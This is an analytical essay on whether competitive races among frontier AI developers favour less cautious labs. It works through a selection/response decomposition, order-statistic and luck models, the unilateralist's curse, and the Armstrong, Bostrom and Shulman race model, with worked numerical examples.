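# Do development races select for the least cautious competitor?

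## The claim and the two ways it could be true

A development race is a contest in which several organisations try to build the same new technology and the first to succeed takes most of the reward. Economists have modelled such contests since at least the late 1970s, at first as patent races, where many firms pay for research and only one gets the patent. In some races, unlike ordinary patent races, the technology can cause a serious accident, preventing one takes time, and the accident may hurt people who never joined the race.

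Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, fits this description. Safety work there includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and adding safeguards if the tests raise concerns. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most such work was still voluntary at the time of the report.

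*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. Racing between developers or states tied for the highest average severity. Assuming no new precautions, the experts put the chance that racing would lead to a catastrophe within five years (more than a million deaths, for example) at 16.6% on average. This figure is expert opinion and can't be checked against past frequencies. The panel also judged AI users and the general public the most exposed to AI risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for them, so the people who decide how careful to be are mostly not the people who would get hurt.

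An entrant is an organisation taking part in the race, and the field is all the entrants. An entrant's caution, written s, is the probability that its system would be safe if that entrant won, and the risk it takes is 1 − s. An entrant's capability is its ability to advance by means other than skipping safety work, such as better researchers or more chips.

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI lead frontier AI. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that their models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Google is next. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's best model at 58 and Google's at 50. People disagree about how many such companies should exist. Wioletta Dziuda, co-author of a model described in UChicago Harris' *Competition Can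 Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe* (2026), suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam calls concentrated power the greatest risk and wants AI spread widely. Allyn's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports a similar fear about an agreed slowdown among the largest firms.

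### The premises

The worry about a crowded race rests on four premises:

1. Entrants differ in caution.
2. Skipping safety work brings speed.
3. Speed decides who wins.
4. A larger field strengthens all of this. It is more likely to include somebody reckless, and it puts everybody under more pressure to hurry.

If all four hold, adding competitors makes the winning system less safe. Each of them is open to question.

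Entrants plausibly differ in caution, but the differences are hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document describing how the company plans to manage risks as its models improve. But caution as defined here is a probability, and readers can't determine it from such a document.

Skipping safety work makes a lab faster because its resources are scarce. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, explains that a lab can use its chips to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, and a chip used for one is unavailable for the others. *To regulate or not* (2019) builds this trade-off into a model in which developers who follow safety procedures bear a cost, while those who ignore them bear none and move faster.

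The time a lab gains by cutting safety work depends on the kind of work it cuts. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a racing lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety and needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each extra percentage point of computing power for capability research saves about 0.11 months, so moving the whole safety budget into capability research would save only about half a month. The calculation leaves out the calendar time that safety work takes, though. A company that skips a two-month round of tests on a finished model gains the full two months, so the premise that caution slows a lab down looks stronger for testing than for safety research.

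Whether a gain of that size matters depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how strongly a small lead determines who takes the prize. In Gan's baseline, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, against one third if all three are level. Gan chose the setting behind this result to make the model reproduce an assumed pace of racing, so the result illustrates decisiveness but does not measure it. In the extreme case, a winner-take-all race, whoever arrives first, even by a day, gets the whole prize. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as increasingly winner-take-all. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, gives some reason to doubt this, describing ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable and the top three companies as within a few months of one another. If customers can switch that easily, coming second may still pay well. But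 when rivals are so close, saving a few weeks on testing can change their order.

Judging whether carelessness helps by how careful the winners of earlier races were would make it look more successful than it was, because careless entrants who crashed or went bankrupt are missing from the sample. This is survivorship bias, which means judging a strategy by its surviving users while overlooking its failures.

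The premise about a larger field of competitors has the most theory behind it. In the usual account, given in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), speed is worth more to a company when it has rivals. A company can expect to overtake rivals by cutting safety spending to go faster, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that everyone may finish in roughly the same relative position, having spent less on safety than they wanted. Dziuda's summary is "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes". But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products can change the result.

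### The winner's expected safety

The argument so far mixes a claim about who wins with a claim about how everyone behaves. A little arithmetic separates them. Let pᵢ be the chance that entrant i wins and sᵢ its caution. The winner's expected safety is the average caution of the entrants, with each entrant weighted by its chance of winning:

S = Σ pᵢsᵢ

Now let the field change, and mark the new values with a prime. Adding and subtracting Σ pᵢ′sᵢ splits the change in S into two sums:

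S′ − S = Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)sᵢ + Σ pᵢ′(sᵢ′ − sᵢ)

The sum on the left is the selection effect. It holds each entrant's caution fixed and measures only the change from different entrants winning. The sum on the right is the response effect, which measures the change from entrants becoming more or less careful because the field changed. A newcomer had no chance of winning before it entered, so its old p is zero. Its s is the caution it has on entry, so it counts only towards selection.

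Suppose two entrants with caution 0.9 and 0.8 win equally often. A third with caution 0.5 then joins and wins 30% of the time, leaving 35% for each of the others. The original two keep their caution levels at first, but later lower them to 0.85 and 0.7 under pressure.

| | Two entrants | Third enters, caution unchanged | First two cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant A: chance of winning, caution | 50%, 0.9 | 35%, 0.9 | 35%, 0.85 |
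| Entrant B: chance of winning, caution | 50%, 0.8 | 35%, 0.8 | 35%, 0.7 |
| Entrant C: chance of winning, caution | – | 30%, 0.5 | 30%, 0.5 |
| Winner's expected safety, S | 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.6925 |

The selection effect lowers the probability that the winning system is safe by 0.105, from 0.85 to 0.745. The response effect lowers it by another 0.0525, to 0.6925. Together they roughly double the chance that the winning system is unsafe, from 15% to about 31%.

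Entrant C is the least cautious of the three and also the least likely to win, but S still falls because C takes its 30% chance of winning from more careful entrants. The least cautious competitor can therefore lower S without being the favourite. A newcomer can also raise S. If C had arrived with caution 0.95 and the others had not reacted, S would have risen to 0.88. When A and B give up equal shares of their chances, as they do here, selection lowers S only if the newcomer's caution is below the field's previous average of 0.85.

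The exact split depends on the order of the two changes. It is equally legitimate to let A and B cut back first, while they still win half the time each, and bring in C afterwards. The response effect is then −0.075 and the selection effect −0.0825. The total is the same, but selection accounts for two thirds of the damage in this example only if C comes in first.

Each effect can exist without the other. If all entrants are equally cautious, S is the same whichever one wins, so the selection effect is zero however many there are, though they may still all cut corners together. If caution is a fixed trait, perhaps because of company culture, the response effect is zero and only the mix of winners can change. The effects also have different remedies, since keeping careless organisations out of the race addresses selection, while a safety rule that binds every entrant mainly addresses the response.

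To predict the response, theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no entrant gains by changing its own choice alone. Such an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Each company might prefer that the whole field slow down, yet lose out if it slows down alone. This is why firms in Dziuda and her co-authors' model may support regulation that constrains them all.

### Total risk

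S concerns only the winner, as do some models. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), for example, models the chance of disaster as depending only on the winning team's precautions. But a laboratory in third place can also have an accident. Total risk is the chance that any entrant causes a catastrophe, and it can rise with the number of entrants even when the winner becomes more careful.

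Suppose that every entrant eventually runs its system, whoever wins, and that the systems fail independently. With cautions of 0.9 and 0.8, the chance that at least one system fails is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Adding the careful newcomer from the example, at 0.95, raises that chance to 31.6%, even though S improves from 0.85 to 0.88. Under these assumptions, an extra entrant lowers total risk only if its arrival makes the others more careful. If the losers instead abandon their projects once somebody has won, total risk stays much closer to the winner's risk.

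Accidents can also happen during the race. Models that allow for this use a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. A hazard of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of a catastrophe over a year. In one version of Gan's model, each lab's project carries its own hazard, and labs may put a smaller share of their computing power into capability research as the number of labs grows. Total risk still increases with each added lab in the cases Gan computed, which run from one lab to five.

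### Who bears the accident

Private harm is damage that falls only on the careless entrant, such as a crash, a ban or lost customers. *To regulate or not* assumes this type of harm, in which a developer that ignores safety may suffer a setback that wipes out its own gains but not its rivals'.

Shared harm is damage that falls on every entrant, whoever caused it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume harm is shared, since a disaster in their model leaves every team with nothing.

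Much of the disagreement about competition and safety arises because writers have different types of harm in mind. Private harm gives an entrant a selfish reason to be careful, and competition can strengthen that reason because disappointed customers can switch to a rival. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition among AI companies will lead them to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, but argues that they neglect research into catastrophic risks.

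When harm is shared, the incentive to be careful is weaker, because a careful entrant bears the full loss from its own delay and remains exposed to everyone else's accidents. Dziuda and her co-authors find that firms may then keep racing even when the expected value of reaching the goal has turned negative. They explain that staying out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by another, so each firm does better to enter and try to come first.

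## Who wins when each entrant's caution is fixed

If no entrant ever changes how careful it is, only the selection effect remains. Its size depends on how much faster carelessness makes an entrant, compared with the other differences between entrants.

### A race won by the highest score

Give each entrant a score

X = c + kr

where c is its capability, r is the risk it takes and k is the speed it gains per unit of risk. The highest score wins. Capability and risk vary across entrants independently of each other, and both follow normal distributions (bell curves), with standard deviations σ_c and σᵣ. This model is an illustration, and the numbers below are round figures, not estimates for any real race.

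The scores are then normal too, with variance σ_c² + k²σᵣ². Capability has no connection with risk here, so the covariance between an entrant's risk and its score comes entirely from the term kr and equals kσᵣ². Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between risk and score:

ρ = kσᵣ / √(σ_c² + k²σᵣ²)

It is 0 if skipping safety work brings no speed and 1 if all entrants are equally capable.

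The best of n scores lies, on average, eₙ standard deviations above the mean, where eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Statisticians call the second trait of a top-ranked draw its concomitant. David and Galambos worked out its average in a result that *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates: for each standard deviation by which the winner's score exceeds the mean, its second trait exceeds its own mean by ρ standard deviations. With μᵣ for the field's mean risk, this gives

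Winner's expected risk = μᵣ + eₙρσᵣ = μᵣ + eₙ · kσᵣ² / √(σ_c² + k²σᵣ²)

Now take a mean risk of 0.2, σᵣ = 0.1 and kσᵣ = σ_c/3, so that a typical difference in risk is worth a third as much speed as a typical difference in capability. The correlation ρ is then about 0.32. (A bell curve with these values puts about 2% of entrants below zero risk, too few to matter.)

| Number of entrants | eₙ | Winner's expected risk | Expected risk of the least cautious entrant |
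|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The winner is riskier than the average entrant, and the gap widens slowly as the field grows. Going from two entrants to ten adds about three percentage points to the winner's risk, and going from ten to a hundred adds about three more.

The winner is also usually not the least cautious entrant. At every field size, the winner's expected risk is only 32% of the way from the field's average to the riskiest entrant's. In a field of ten, the least cautious entrant wins roughly one race in five, about twice as often as it would if all entrants had equal chances.

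These results depend on k, which measures how much speed an entrant gains by taking more risk. If a typical difference in risk affected speed as much as a typical difference in capability, the winner of a ten-entrant race would have an expected risk of 0.31. If it affected speed only a tenth as much, the expected risk would be 0.22. The winner's expected risk is higher with two entrants in the first case, at 0.24, than with a hundred in the second. Estimating k is therefore a better first step than counting competitors when judging how dangerous selection is. On Gan's figures, k is small for safety research but larger for tests that delay a finished model.

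The spread of capability matters as well. Among companies as close together as Cotra describes, σ_c is small, which strengthens the selection for risk.

The spread of caution matters even more. As long as carelessness is a minor source of speed, the winner's excess risk is roughly eₙkσᵣ²/σ_c, which grows with the square of σᵣ. Doubling the differences in caution therefore roughly quadruples the winner's excess risk, because the differences are larger and also have more influence on who wins.

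### When the ablest entrants are also the most careful

The formula assumes that capability and caution are unrelated. Let κ be the correlation between them. The covariance between risk and score then becomes kσᵣ² − κσ_cσᵣ, and the winner's expected risk is

μᵣ + eₙσᵣ · (kσᵣ − κσ_c) / √(σ_c² + k²σᵣ² − 2κkσᵣσ_c)

The fraction turns negative when κ exceeds kσᵣ/σ_c, which is one third in the example. Above that point, careful entrants are more likely to win, because their capability more than makes up for the time they spend on safety. Each added entrant then lowers the winner's expected risk. At κ = 0.5, that risk is 0.19 with two entrants, 0.17 with ten and 0.15 with a hundred. At κ = −0.5, where the most capable entrants tend to be the most reckless, the winner of a ten-entrant race has an expected risk of 0.31.

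If kσᵣ is larger than σ_c, the threshold is above 1, so no correlation can reverse the effect. Carelessness then adds so much speed that the winner will tend to be risky even if the most able entrants are also the most careful.

Capability and caution could plausibly be positively correlated. The habits that make an engineering team productive, such as careful measurement and quick correction of faults, also help it find dangerous behaviour in a model. Good researchers may prefer to work somewhere that takes the danger seriously. A rich company can pay for both more chips and a larger safety team. But safety work competes with capability research for staff and chips, which lowers the correlation. A record of success would also lower it if it made an able team overconfident.

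κ is almost impossible to measure directly among the leading companies. There are only five or six of them, so nobody could tell a true correlation of one third from chance, even if caution were easy to observe.

Capability and caution can be correlated among the entrants without making the winner any safer. Suppose that only organisations above a certain score reach the frontier. The less capable ones that get there will mostly be those that took large risks, so capability and caution will go together among the entrants even if they are unrelated in the wider population. But the filter doesn't change how risk varies with score, so the winner is still riskier, on average, than the field it came from.

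### Entrants with erratic results

In the model above, carelessness raises an entrant's average speed. Carelessness might instead make progress less predictable, increasing the chances of both very fast and very slow results. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, studied how unpredictability affects the chance of winning when only first place counts.

March compared one organisation with N rivals. Each organisation's performance is a single draw from a normal distribution, and the rivals all share the same mean and variance. If the organisation had the same mean and variance as its rivals, it would win with probability 1/(N + 1). It has a competitive advantage if it wins more often than that.

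Against one rival, the organisation with the higher mean performance has the advantage, regardless of variance. If the means are equal, each side wins half the time, because a wide spread produces bad results as often as good ones. Against two or more rivals, higher variance helps because an organisation has to beat the best of several results. Its good results matter more, while a terrible result is no worse for it than a mediocre one, since both lose. March found that variance matters more as the number of rivals grows, and that in the limit the mean becomes irrelevant.

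An example shows how quickly the odds change as the number of rivals grows. Suppose an organisation's average is half a standard deviation below its rivals' and its variance is twice theirs. Against one rival it wins about 39% of the time, which is less than an even chance. Against ten it wins about 9%, exactly its even share. Against a hundred it wins about 2%, twice its even share, so it is more likely to win than any single rival despite its lower average.

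This gives a second reason to expect a crowded race to favour careless entrants, but only if their performance also varies more, since that is the kind of variance March means. A lab that relies entirely on an untried design has highly uncertain progress but may still test its models thoroughly, while a lab that follows the standard recipe and skips the tests makes predictable progress and is dangerous.

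March also considered what happens when an organisation becomes more reliable. Standard procedures and accumulated knowledge usually narrow the spread of results. If they remove only bad outcomes, they reduce the chance of coming last without affecting the chance of coming first. If they also remove exceptionally good outcomes, they can lower the chance of winning even while raising the average. The same distinction applies to safety work. A test that catches a failing training run early prevents some bad outcomes and barely reduces the chance of coming first, whereas a rule that forbids unfamiliar methods altogether also prevents some exceptionally good outcomes.

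In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) found an extreme case of scatter helping entrants win in a large field. In a simulated tournament, 300 contestants put probabilities on 100 events and were penalised by the square of each error. Their typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. In two-person contests, a perfect forecaster won 87% of the time against one with typical errors of 10 points. But the winner of the full tournament was most often around the hundredth most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

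The best forecasters gave almost the same answers and so got almost the same score, like a single contestant. Mid-ranked forecasters' answers scattered around the true probabilities, and there were so many of these forecasters that a few happened to err towards what occurred. The paradox disappeared once Aldous gave even the best contestants sizeable errors. It also depends on contestants making independent errors, which Aldous considers unrealistic for people who judge the same evidence.

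Aldous contrasts forecasting with sport, where a mistake usually loses points and rarely turns out to be lucky. Building an AI system is probably closer to sport, since a failed training run wastes months. An AI race should therefore favour erratic entrants less than the forecasting tournament does, though March's argument gives no reason to expect the effect to disappear.

### Luck and the traits of winners

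Luck works differently when it affects all entrants alike. In a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, performance depends on merit and on a process that amplifies early success, such as word of mouth (Liu and Tsay, *A normative theory of luck*, 2023). Contestants differ more in how strongly this process helps them than in merit. The top performers are therefore those whose early luck was amplified most, and those just below them have the highest average merit.

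Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 music chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at only about 40 to 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next result. Denrell and Liu note in *Exceptional Performance* that someone can also reach the top without amplification, by making a wild prediction that happens to come true.

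The chart data concern musical success, and the performance of an artist's next single is an imperfect measure of talent. Still, the model gives a reason not to assume that a winner's methods explain its victory. If an unusually careless company won a race, its carelessness might have contributed no more than early luck did.

Luck also weakens selection for risk, because the more it decides the race, the closer the winner's expected risk is to the field's average. If the score includes a luck term, X = c + kr + luck, the variance of luck is added to the other variances under the square root in the formula. When luck varies as much as capability does, the winner's expected risk in a field of ten falls from 0.25 to about 0.24.

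Normally distributed luck only weakens selection, but Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, show that other kinds of luck can undo it. They simulated 50 firms, each equally likely to have high skill (worth 1) or low skill (worth 0). A firm's performance was its skill plus a luck term that never changed. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%.

When luck followed a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms kept rising. With a long-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution, the share rose at first and later fell back close to the original 50%. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

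The decline happens because the bar for survival keeps rising. Skill helps a firm clear a moderately high bar, but only huge luck can clear an extremely high one, and a single unit of skill then makes almost no difference. A distribution is long-tailed if a draw that exceeds some very large value c almost certainly exceeds c + 1 as well. Denrell and colleagues proved that the share of skilled firms among the survivors returns to its starting level if and only if luck has a long-tailed distribution.

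The result holds only under two conditions. First, luck has to persist. When the simulated firms drew new luck in every period, each period was a fresh test, so selection kept raising skill even with the long tail. Second, survival has to depend on relative performance, because a fixed threshold never becomes so high that skill stops mattering. Even when both conditions hold, more selection in this model leaves survivors less skilled than less selection would, but never less skilled than an unselected group.

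"Skill" in their mathematics stands for any trait that improves performance, which could include a willingness to skip safety work. If luck is persistent and long-tailed, tougher competition would at first raise the share of risk-takers among the survivors, then let it fall back towards their share among the entrants. The slow, steady rise in the table above depends on luck following a bell curve. If a race were decided by one freak breakthrough that gave a lasting lead, the winner of a very large field would be about as cautious as the average entrant. Nobody knows which distribution describes luck in frontier AI. The question matters less with the handful of companies now at the front than it would with hundreds, because a few draws rarely reach the extreme values where the two kinds of luck give different results.

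### Errors of judgement

The arguments so far depend on entrants having different attitudes to safety or different work habits. But even when all entrants are equally conscientious, one may act recklessly in a large field because some will misjudge the danger.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N actors, any one of whom can take some step that affects everybody. All of them want to take it only if it would do more good than harm. Its true value is V*, but each actor sees only an estimate, equal to V* plus an independent random error. If V* is negative, a single actor wrongly judges the step worthwhile with probability p, and the chance that at least one of them does so is

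P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose that deploying some AI system would be a mistake, with a true value of −1, and that the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 0.16 probability of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one actor deploys is about 0.50 with four actors, 0.58 with five and 0.82 with ten. This is known as the unilateralist's curse. It arises even though no actor is selfish or biased towards action, because deployment depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group, which is usually too high. On average, it is too high by 1.16 standard deviations with five actors and 1.54 with ten (the same eₙ as before). A bidder who wins an auction by overestimating the prize has the same problem, known as the winner's curse.

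Bostrom and colleagues give the introduction of rabbits to Australia as one historical case. Many people could have released rabbits, but the grazier Thomas Austin did so in 1859, expecting a dozen or two to do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. The curse is worst when a release is irreversible, because everyone else's restraint then makes no difference.

The figures of 0.58 and 0.82 assume that the actors err independently and that each acts alone. Changing either assumption makes a large difference:

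| Arrangement, with each actor misjudging with probability 0.16 | Five actors | Ten actors |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone, independent errors | 58% | 82% |
| Each acts alone, errors correlated at 0.5 | 41% | 54% |
| One chosen actor decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote, independent errors | 3% | 0.2% |
| All estimates pooled, independent errors | 1% | 0.1% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse because they leave fewer independent chances of a mistake. If their errors were identical, ten actors would be no more dangerous than one. AI companies that read the same research and run similar tests probably share many of their errors. But shared errors also make pooling estimates less effective, since averaging cannot remove a mistake that every actor makes. With a correlation of 0.5, pooling the estimates of five actors leaves a 10% chance of a harmful deployment, compared with 1% if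 their errors were independent.

In the lower rows, a larger group can be much safer than a small one when errors are independent. Ten actors who vote or pool what they know make fewer mistakes than five because each adds evidence. The danger in the top row comes from letting any one actor's judgement decide the outcome.

Pooling is not always practical, because actors may not know who the others are and the information may be dangerous to share. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss deference, in which an actor keeps its own opinion but leaves the decision to a law, a vote or an agreed decision-maker. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, reduces the risk to that of a single actor. American microbiologists deferred to one another in 1974 by agreeing to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the safety concerns together. The pause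 lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

Actors who can't communicate can still raise their standards. If the values of possible projects are themselves normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1, the best common rule for two actors is to go ahead only when the estimated value exceeds 0.54. For four actors, the threshold is 1. In the example above, that stricter threshold cuts the chance of a harmful deployment by four actors from about 50% to 9%, but they will also pass up some projects worth doing.

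*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* takes this reasoning further. An actor who cares only about the outcome should notice that its choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' inaction is evidence against the project. Suppose five actors each have a private judgement that is right 75% of the time, and good and bad projects are equally common. If one actor favours a project and learns that the other four are against it, the chance that the project is good is less than 4%, so a sensible actor would hold back.

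But if everyone held back for this reason regardless of their private judgement, nobody could infer anything from the others' inaction, and a favourable judgement would again be a good reason to act. The solution is an equilibrium in which actors with a favourable judgement go ahead only some of the time. With 15 such actors, each does so with a probability of about 15%. The chance that a harmful project goes ahead is then about 43%, compared with 99% if all of them followed their own judgement, and it does not approach 100% as the group grows. A majority vote would reduce the chance to about 2%.

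People also disagree about whether the curse has done more harm than good in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not support a general rule of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues accept that much recognised progress began with people who defied the majority, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as an awkward case for their proposal. They reply that successful defiance may be easier to remember than failed defiance, a form of survivorship bias, and that the curse may have offset excessive deference to authority in the past. Both replies are reasonable, but neither settles the historical question. The mathematical result is more secure because it concerns only steps that are in fact harmful. When a step is beneficial, having many independent actors makes it more likely that somebody takes it.

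Competing companies have less reason to hold back than the public-spirited actors in these models. An actor who cares only about the common good can ignore cases where someone else would go ahead anyway, since its choice then changes nothing. A company racing for a prize has to consider those cases, because it may still win the prize by deploying before its rival.

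## How much caution teams choose in the simplest race

When teams can choose how careful to be, having more competitors may change their choices as well as who wins. Armstrong and colleagues built the simplest model of this choice, released as a report in 2013 and published in *AI and Society* in 2016. In the model, more competitors usually mean more danger, but the danger does not come from careless teams winning.

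### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is an independent random draw between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so s is caution as defined earlier, except that teams now choose it.

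Apart from a constant, this is the earlier score c + kr with k = 1. A team gains one unit of score by dropping all its precautions, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with carelessness. The largest possible difference in capability affects the score as much as dropping every precaution when μ = 1, and five times as much when μ = 5.

A team receives 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e is enmity, the loss a team feels when a rival succeeds, and it is the same for all teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

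A team that lowers s is more likely to win, but a disaster becomes more likely if it wins. The Nash equilibrium depends on what the teams know about capabilities.

### No information

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that research groups know their resources but not how hard AI is to build or which route leads to it.

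All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, whatever the number of teams. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's victory is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is ε · es/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

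s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With e = 1 and μ = 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Adding teams raises the risk here because each team is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about what would happen if it did.

This also leaves the teams worse off. With two teams at these values, each expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both were completely safe.

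### Private information

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues assume that more capable teams end up with higher scores, since otherwise a team would do better by discarding some of its capability. A team therefore wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

If it lowers its safety by ε, it also beats rivals slightly abler than itself. A rival's score rises by 1 − s′(x) for each unit of capability, where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The cut therefore lets the team overtake rivals that are up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) abler. Multiplying by the probability density of the best rival at x, and by the value es of winning, gives

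Gain = ε · es(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / [(1 − s′(x))μⁿ⁻¹]

Cost = ε · (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹

Equating the two and cancelling leaves es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′(x)). A straight line through zero solves this equation:

s(x) = x/K, or 1 if that is smaller, where K = e(n − 1) + 1

Only teams with capability below K choose less than full caution, and the weakest choose the least. The probability of disaster is the expected value of 1 − s(x), where x is the capability of the most capable team. This equals 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)K] if μ is below K, and (K/μ)ⁿ/(n + 1) otherwise.

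### Public information

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's choice of safety depends on its capability lead, Δ, over the second most capable team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning at that level would be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

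For example, with enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses s = 0.4, which carries a 60% risk of disaster. The second team could win only by choosing s below 0.2, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because it values a victory by the leader half as much as its own.

Averaging over all possible leads gives the probability of disaster when μ is at least e:

1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] · [1 − (1 − e/μ)ⁿ⁺¹]

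When μ is smaller than e, the last bracket is simply 1.

### Two teams and five

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster, with the figure for two teams first and the figure for five second:

| Enmity and range of capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50%, 80% | 67%, 83% | 67%, 83% |
| e = 1, μ = 5 | 0%, 0% | 5.3%, 17% | 19%, 39% |
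| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0%, 60% | 56%, 72% | 42%, 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 5 | 0%, 0% | 3.0%, 1.3% | 9.7%, 22% |

The race is safer when enmity (e) is lower and when capability (μ) matters more. It is never more dangerous when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they do. Knowing rivals' capabilities as well as their own (public information) can make the race safer or more dangerous than knowing only their own (private information). At e = 0.5, public information is safer than private information when μ = 1 and more dangerous when μ = 5. With two teams, public and private information are equally dangerous at μ = 1.67.

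At high μ, public information becomes more dangerous than private information because a single close rival is enough to make the leader cut corners. Under private information, the winner takes a large risk only if every team is weak. As μ grows, the probability of a close rival falls in proportion to 1/μ, while the probability that every team is weak falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ.

### When more teams make the race safer

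Five teams are safer than two in only one cell of the table, the one with private information, e = 0.5 and μ = 5. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks when capabilities are private, and that the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete.

That is only part of the explanation, because adding teams also raises K, the capability below which a team cuts corners, from 1.5 with two teams to 3 with five. If five teams each followed the two-team rule, s = x/1.5, the probability of disaster would fall from 3.0% with two teams to 0.04%, because the most capable of five teams hardly ever has a capability below 1.5. With K at 3, the five teams cut corners more readily, and the probability is 1.3%.

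This is a version of the split between selection and response, with the rule that links safety to capability held fixed in the first step. At μ = 1, selection lowers the risk from 56% to 44%, and the response then raises it to 72%. In both examples, selection makes the race safer and the response makes it more dangerous, so the net change depends on which effect is larger.

The benefit of extra teams also runs out. Still with private information, e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk changes with the size of the field as follows:

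| Teams | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of disaster | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 17% | 55% |

No team can be more capable than μ, but K keeps growing, so eventually even the most capable possible team gives up some caution. For any fixed μ and positive enmity, the risk approaches 100% as the number of teams grows, whatever the teams know. The exception therefore holds only in small fields where capability matters a great deal. Frontier AI is a small field, but nobody has measured its μ.

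### The ablest team wins

In this model of a race to the bottom, the most capable team wins, not the least careful one. With no information, all teams are equally careful, so the most capable team has the highest score. With private information, the most capable team is at least as careful as any other. With public information, it is more careful than the runner-up, which must give up an extra Δ of safety to draw level.

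Adding teams therefore increases the danger only through the response effect. Excluding careless teams would not help, because any team in the same position would make the same choice. Armstrong and colleagues instead suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them and favouring technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

This result depends on teams having the same attitudes. If enmity varied and each team knew only its own, the more hostile of two equally able teams would cut more corners, because it would lose more if its rival succeeded. It could then beat a slightly more able but less hostile team, so selection would favour carelessness. The model gives every team the same enmity, so it provides no evidence that such selection is absent from real races.

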